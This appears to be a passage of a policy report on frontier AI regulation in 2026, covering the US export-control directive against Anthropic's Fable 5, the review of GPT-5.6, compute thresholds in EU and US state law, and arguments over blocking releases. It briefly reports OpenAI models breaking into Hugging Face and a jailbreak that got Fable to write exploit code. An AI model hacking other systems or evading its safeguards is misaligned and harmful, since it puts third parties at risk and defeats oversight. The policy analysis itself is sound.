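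CAISI tests models only with the developer's consent, as AISI does in Britain, and it cannot stop a release. But unlike AISI, it belongs to a department that administers export controls, so the commerce secretary oversees both the tests and a power to restrict what companies provide to foreigners.

Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was much lighter. An unsigned draft had proposed that developers submit models 90 days in advance, and the final order cut this to 30 (IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*).

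The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and setting a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

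- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the partner stage, not just before general release. The order doesn't provide for a verdict at the end of them, so it gives officials no power to refuse a model and doesn't specify when a developer may proceed. The benchmarks test only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not count as covered.

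The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export-control law ten days later without formally contradicting the president.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the preceding weeks, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic received the directive at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane's lawyers represented an Anthropic customer that sued the government over the directive,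 so the firm is not a neutral observer.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

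Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published an assessment that contradicts it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have run those tests after the directive, but they make it harder to see why the model had to be withdrawn so abruptly.

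The government eased the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This version, which had fewer safeguards, returned first because officials could approve its users one organisation at a time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, the version meant for everyone, the next day.

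By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

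According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This aim is much broader than closing a gap in a cyber filter, and a developer could not easily know in advance how to meet it.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it first released them to a small group of partners and shared the partners' names with the government. Officials had asked for this, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest of the three models, was below the "critical" cyber level in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

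About 20 partners had access while CAISI evaluated the model. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. He said the approval process involved Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July.

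No official ordered OpenAI to wait. The company said it was cooperating because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks. It objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was also deciding which partner organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that these decisions covered Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House described participation as voluntary.

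### The export-control law behind the directive

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a licence for sending particular goods, software or technology abroad. Its regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). BIS usually makes rules publicly, but it can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately.

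BIS often uses such letters in the chip trade to stop sales to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the directive to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That concern was plausible, given how well these models can hack, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe wider worries in Washington about misuse by foreign military intelligence. But the regulation covers only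 listed countries, while the directive also cut off people from other countries, such as a Canadian employee of an American software company.

A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model is an export, since the user never receives the weights or the code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, and that advice is still on its website. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS control remote access, which implies that BIS lacks that power now.

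The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology. A foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself complained of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument strained. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct some of the source code. If sharing object code is not a controlled release despite the possibility of laborious copying, it is hard to see why that possibility should make sharing a model's answers one.

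Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, in which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter targeted the models as a whole and named no such items. Still, Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the directive's legal basis was at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

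The government's position is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably releases technology. The legal basis looks weak for the vast majority of people affected, who only typed questions into a service.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, as the order required, but told a handful of companies that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies not briefed on the framework might decline a review whose terms they didn't know. Officials still planned a public event to promote the framework.

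The framework is known to leave out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that a scheme based on cooperation with developers was never likely to reach Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike or what happens when CAISI and a developer disagree.

The White House had still not released the text by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the text covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing was already urgent in Britain, where AISI had lost early access to new models in September after a White House request.

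The order classified the benchmarks, and there are good reasons to keep them secret. Publishing the test tasks would help developers train models to pass them, and a detailed account of dangerous abilities could help attackers. Neither reason would justify hiding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object.

### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

Federal policy began to focus on companies' internal safeguards after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading companies at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems,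 to accept outside audits, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

The administration announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

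In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the document as a path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

The commitment originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The deadlines below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

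| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

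These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, since anyone can ask on 1 January which auditor a company has hired. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and each company writes its own minimum standards, as under California's law. None of the five items requires a company to delay a model. State law may give the promises some indirect force, because a developer that falsely claimed to have the promised controls might break California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

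### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The administration says that participation is voluntary and that no licensing system exists. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

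Informal review has advantages. Officials can act quickly, as they did three days after Fable 5's release, whereas the EU usually begins with a dialogue. They can also draw on secret intelligence and adjust each request to the model. The review of GPT-5.6 delayed OpenAI by only 13 days. A short stage of partner-only access can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic intended with Mythos Preview. Small companies with unremarkable models face no paperwork.

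Critics on both left and right call the result a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's compliance two weeks later showed the threat had worked. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the directive as the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. Kessler's testimony supports both papers. When a congressman questioned whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they did not follow the order's process.

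The review would be voluntary, rather than a form of licensing, if a developer could refuse it and launch without reprisal. No leading American developer is publicly known to have tried this since June, so the evidence is indirect, but Kessler's remark, Lutnick's right to reimpose controls and the approval of GPT-5.6 make refusal look risky. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic probably have to treat federal review as a requirement for their strongest models. Developers of weaker or open-weight models don't seem to face the same pressure.

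A developer under this system has fewer protections than an applicant for an ordinary licence, who can usually read the criteria, get a written decision and appeal it. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

The secrecy also leaves room for abuse. The Center for American Progress suggests that officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company if the president's family has invested in its competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but under the current arrangement the public would have little chance of finding out. It concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

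### What a developer could challenge in court

Courts have little to review when a developer agrees to a government request. OpenAI would struggle to persuade a judge to cancel a restriction it had accepted, unless it could show that officials had threatened it. A company also could not sue to enforce the promise of voluntary review, because Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

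A directive is easier to challenge in court. A developer could argue that BIS exceeded its powers because a hosted model's answers are not exports, or because a rule about military intelligence in listed countries can't justify a worldwide restriction. It could also argue that courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary or poorly reasoned. A judge might therefore never consider whether the Amazon report justified the withdrawal.

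Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It claimed that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. But that protection is part of economic sanctions law, and Lutnick had relied on a different statute. Legion dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)), so no court ruled on the directive.

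Anthropic could also have claimed that the government was punishing it. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) had warned in June against assuming that the government would lose a case over Fable, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security.

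Timing may deter a developer from suing more than the law does. Anthropic publicly called the directive unjustified, but it negotiated and had its models back within three weeks, sooner than most lawsuits reach a judgment. It also needed the goodwill of the same officials for its next release. A ruling is therefore more likely to come from a lawsuit by a customer with less to lose, or after a ban that lasts for months, unless Congress first passes one of the bills that would give the government formal power to restrict models.

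## Which models the laws cover

The European Union and the three US states start with training compute to decide which models their laws cover, but they set different thresholds. The states also consider the developer's revenue, and the European Commission can also decide that a model is covered. The US federal government relies on classified tests of hacking ability, while China's rules depend on whether a service reaches the public. Britain has no law on frontier releases.

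| Regime | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, lower line | More than 10²³ operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Basic duties for general-purpose models |
| EU, upper line | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Systemic-risk duties |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | Basic duties of a frontier developer |
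| California, New York, Illinois | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Full duties of a large frontier developer |
| US federal, Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber threshold | Voluntary review before release |
| China | Service to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Filing and security assessment |

China can require a filing for a modest public chatbot but not for a far more capable in-house model, because its test does not depend on a model's size or ability.

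### The two European lines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower threshold at 10²³ operations, about the amount developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only an indication. A model trained with ten times as much compute purely to transcribe speech would exceed the threshold but do too few kinds of task to count as general-purpose. A model below the threshold could count if it were unusually versatile.

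The AI Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. The Act presumes that a model above it matches the most advanced models. A developer that disagrees can submit actual or forecast benchmark results, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers a model that can plan cyberattacks a systemic risk even if a filter blocks every such request. Once the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only for new reasons.

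This test compares a model with competing models rather than with a fixed level of danger, and the European Commission expects the threshold to rise as capabilities increase. In 2028 a developer could argue that a new model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview was no longer among the most advanced. The model could still do the same damage to a network whose defences had not improved.

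### What goes into the count

European developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for the main training run, for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating private synthetic data. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it starts from an existing model or merges several, it adds the compute that went into those models.

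It can leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- safety tests and other evaluations;
- failed experiments that taught only the staff something;
- the training of a "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns from;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever scores well.

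The US statutes define covered models much more briefly. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks and trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Illinois act and the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), use the same definition.

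None of the three mentions synthetic data or failed experiments. They also don't specify whether reinforcement learning includes the answers a model generates during training, which can take up much of the compute. The wording seems broad enough to include them, but a developer just below the threshold has a reason to read it narrowly.

The state laws and the EU rules can both apply before training ends. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold. In the EU, a company should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins and keep monitoring it afterwards.

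New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). California has no such exemption. The difference matters little for now, because few universities could pay for 10²⁶ operations.

### A worked example

For many language models, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, so putting their full size into the formula would overstate the compute.

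Suppose a company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

A training run of about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations is almost ten times the upper European threshold but 4% below the American one. If reinforcement learning then adds another 20%, the total rises to about 1.15 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the American threshold too.

The company can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would take about 90 days to perform 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations.

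| | Developer with revenue of $400 million | Developer with revenue of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU, with or without the reinforcement learning | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| US states, 9.6 × 10²⁵ in total | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| US states, 1.15 × 10²⁶ in total | Short transparency report, incident reports, ban on false statements | Also a safety framework and risk summaries, registration in New York and Illinois, and an audit in Illinois |

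Smaller frontier developers still have duties under California law. The statute uses its $500 million revenue threshold only to separate large frontier developers from the rest, although CSIS and some other commentators describe the law as covering only companies above that threshold.

Revenue means the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates from all business in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with $400 million in sales is therefore "large" if it belongs to a group that earns billions. Money raised from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing is not "large". New York used to define large developers by compute and switched to revenue in its 2026 rewrite, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

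Whether a law covers a model can also depend on the accuracy of an estimate. The Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the example's estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁵ could mean a true figure anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. That whole range is above the European threshold, but the American threshold falls near the middle of it, and the state laws set no margin of error.

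### When another company changes the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it makes a significant change, which normally means using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations, a third is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so a company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to adapt it would normally not take on those duties.

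The answer changes if the first company keeps its compute secret and the second can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold then falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The second company is now well above the threshold and takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, even though it has done exactly the same work. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach its one-third threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

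In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations of compute. The second company has used only a fifth of that amount, so it appears to have no duties, even though its modified model took about 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations in total. The first company didn't make the changes, so perhaps nobody has to publish a transparency report on the modified model. The Illinois General Assembly left out the wording about what the person has used, and its definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A court could read this to include the second company.

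California's S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, would have explicitly covered fine-tuning that took at least 10²⁵ operations and cost at least $10 million, according to CSIS.

### How many models pass each line

The research group Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of large models, which CSIS used for a count in May 2026. Epoch AI has also made forecasts, and others appear in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* and in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

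| Line | Models counted | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 11 in 2020, 81 by 2024 (Epoch AI) | None given |
| 10²⁵ | About 18 in May 2026 (CSIS) | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) |
| 10²⁶ | 3 in May 2026 (CSIS) | About 30 by 2027 (Crowell & Moring); over 200 by 2030 (Epoch AI) |

The current figures are rough. An older Epoch AI survey identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵, nearly twice as many as CSIS reports, so the count depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. The three models CSIS counted above 10²⁶ were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Claude Mythos Preview was not among them, although it had already alarmed the White House. It may well have exceeded 10²⁶, but outsiders can't establish that without figures from Anthropic.

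The forecasts are more worrying for the EU than for the US states. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth could make 10²⁶ hard to use as a regulatory threshold within a few years. But one developer can release many models, so 200 models could come from fewer than 200 companies, and the revenue test limits the heaviest American duties to big businesses. The EU has no such second test. Unless the Commission raises its threshold, it may have to supervise hundreds of models, many of them unremarkable, as the Code of Practice's drafters feared.

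### Dangerous models below the line

A model well below the frontier can sometimes do what made a larger model alarming. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote the exploit that led the government to restrict Fable 5. One task doesn't show that small models are as dangerous as large ones overall, but no compute threshold would have identified this ability.

Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved in a year, a company could match the 1.15 × 10²⁶-operation model in the example with about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations and have no duties under the state laws. DeepSeek's R1 made legislators aware of this problem in early 2025. It reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although CSIS notes that the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more.

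Distillation widens the gap, because a small model can learn from a large model's answers without repeating the large model's training. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. One trillion of those tokens are private answers from the 400-billion-parameter model, and generating them takes roughly another 8 × 10²³ operations. The total under the EU rules is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the upper threshold, because the larger model's own training doesn't count.

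An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Lawmakers removed the clause without replacing it, and CSIS thinks they were probably right, since other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the clause would not have covered. But that is a good argument for broadening the clause instead of removing it.

None of these laws counts the computation used to run a model either, though a customer with a large budget can use more of it to get better results than you would expect from the model's training compute.

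Specialised models can fall outside these laws however large they are. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably not meet the states' requirement of broad training data and general output, and it generates none of the content that the Commission looks for. President Biden's revoked order set a separate threshold for biological models, but the state laws do not, so Governor Newsom's complaint that S.B. 1047 overlooked specialised models also applies to the law he signed a year later.

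### Why legislators still use compute

Compute remains attractive mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The European Commission also favors compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

A high compute threshold also spares small companies, which California wanted to avoid burdening while it followed the most advanced systems. A firm that trains a model with 10²⁴ operations can be sure that S.B. 53 doesn't apply, without hiring a lawyer or running tests. Under a law that covered every "dangerous" model, the firm would first have to prove that its model was safe.

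Under California's statute, a good definition should let developers determine before training whether the law applies to them, be simple to apply, and allow outsiders to verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well but the third poorly. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark results. This is circular, because compute is meant to indicate the model's ability and outsiders have to infer it from that ability. A regulator that can demand records, like the AI Office, doesn't have this problem.

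### Capability tests and company size

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do, which is what the laws are about. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the state laws would treat them alike, although their results on AISI's hardest cyber simulation clearly differed.

If a law covers models based on how capable they prove in tests, the developer learns whether its model is covered only near the end of training, after it has spent most of the money. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to test lightly. Government testers could solve that problem, but they would have to examine many models just to find out which ones the law covers.

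The federal scheme already works this way for cyber ability. Its threshold is classified, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials may therefore be able to widen or narrow their review without public notice or consultation. A classified threshold would be hard to defend in a law that imposed fines, because a company could break the law without being able to look up the rule.

Other legislators focus on the company. Much of the danger depends on how well a developer guards its weights, supervises its staff and controls models before release, and the compute used to train one model is a poor guide to these practices. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about which version of a model the law covers.

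Revenue is a crude test of which developers a law should cover, because a start-up can have $5 billion and no sales. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, uses spending instead. As CSIS describes it, the bill would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months. This would cover a start-up that spent heavily before making any sales, as well as a relatively cheap model that came out of an expensive research programme. It would still miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model on a small budget.

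In principle, the EU's approach handles these cases best. It presumes that a model trained with enough compute is covered, but a developer can rebut that presumption for a large but weak model, and the Commission can designate a small but strong one. However, someone has to notice the small model first, and the AI Office had few evaluators when enforcement began. The US states' rule is simpler and easier to apply, but they would have to pass a new law to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

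### How each trigger can change

The EU can change its rules fastest among the regimes with a published compute line. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the upper line when technological developments make this necessary. It does this by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also add benchmarks, which would bring the EU closer to a capability trigger. The 10²³ line and the one-third rule are only in the guidelines, so the Commission can revise them itself, although the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

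California's Department of Technology must make recommendations on the law's definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It must consider thresholds in international standards and adopt a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose, but only the legislature can change the text. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that it might need to do so because models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks.

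An earlier draft of S.B. 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if such developers became dangerous. CSIS compares this with the European Commission's power to designate models, but the attorney general could not have brought any developer under the law unless the legislature passed another act.

New York's new office must recommend any updates in an annual report starting in 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same starting in 2029. New York's office could probably decide by rule whether synthetic data counts towards the total, but not replace the figure of 10²⁶, which is in the statute. If the forecast of about 30 models above that threshold by 2027 is right, that number will have grown tenfold before either state receives its first official recommendations.

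## Whether a government should be able to block a release

China's internet regulator can refuse a chatbot's filing, and the European Commission can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Neither the US states nor Britain has given anyone a comparable power over frontier models. In June 2026 the US government stopped one release with export controls and delayed another with a request. Members of Congress have since proposed several laws that would let the government block a model openly.

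Some of these proposals would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval for every covered model. Others would let the developer release a model unless an official blocks it. The choice matters most when a regulator falls behind. Suppose five models arrive at once and officials have time to test only two. Licensing keeps the other three off the market even if they are safe, while a power to block lets all three be released even if one is dangerous. Licensing also requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a power to block usually requires officials to show that it isn't.

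Congress could also combine the two. Under American merger law, companies must notify the government of a large merger and wait, usually for 30 days. They may then complete it unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. An AI law on this pattern would give officials a fixed period to test a model, after which the developer could release it if they hadn't objected. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also mentions 30 days, but it doesn't settle what happens when they run out.

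### The case for a power to block

An influential early argument for such powers is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It identifies three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to others. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement. Licensing is one option, which it considers suitable only for the riskiest activities.

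The main reason to act before release is that some harm can't be undone. If a model helps someone make a contagious pathogen, shutting the model down the next day won't stop the outbreak. Lawsuits can't fully replace prevention either, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The threat of damages therefore gives it little extra reason to guard against a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over.

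Developers also profit from releasing models quickly, because the first company to launch wins customers and investors, while people outside the company bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Even a careful manager may worry that two more months of testing would mean losing the market to a competitor. A rule that binds every leading developer reduces that pressure. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and failed as a result.

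In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged senators to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They didn't ask for licences, but a binding standard would achieve little if a company could release a model that failed it and face only a fine.

Supporters of a statute can also point out that the government already intervenes without clear rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) treats the export controls on Fable 5 as an improvised response and argues that Congress should legislate. Even an opponent of licensing might accept this argument, since a statute could require officials to meet a deadline, give reasons and defend their decision in court. But unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against hosted models, officials could use whichever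 power had fewer safeguards.

### The case against

Delaying a release can harm safety as well as business. While officials review a model that is good at finding software flaws, most hospitals and software maintainers can't use it to find their own. Blocking a closed model may also delay access to similar hacking abilities by only a few months, because Chinese open models have been catching up that fast in AISI's hacking tests. Defenders could use those months to repair important systems, but a permanent ban on one American model might do little more to prevent hacking than a temporary one.

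Blocking releases could also concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would give those companies and the government great power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate harmful uses. Rules on use do little to stop criminals, but Howard's concern remains serious because a developer that is banned from releasing a model still has the model.

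Licensing could also protect established companies from competition, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They added that falling training costs would make powerful models hard to contain. Supporters can reply that licensing could be limited to frontier developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five of these in the US. Most start-ups would then be exempt, but a successful one would need a licence just as it began to compete with the leading laboratories, whose own methods might have shaped the licensing tests.

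Officials could also abuse the power to block a release. A government might delay a model from a company that had criticised it, or quickly approve one from a friendly company. A US federal court has found that one government action against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation. Clear criteria and an independent judge would make an unjustified refusal easier to overturn, but they would offer less protection against an official who puts off a decision by repeatedly asking for more tests.

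Finally, officials may not know enough to make good decisions. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Holding a model back for review is worth the cost if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the review finds the flaw and leads to a fix, H is the harm it would otherwise cause, and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose the delay costs $1 billion and the harm would be $100 billion. If the review catches half of all serious flaws, it is worthwhile when p is above 2%. If it catches only one in 20, p has to be above 20%.

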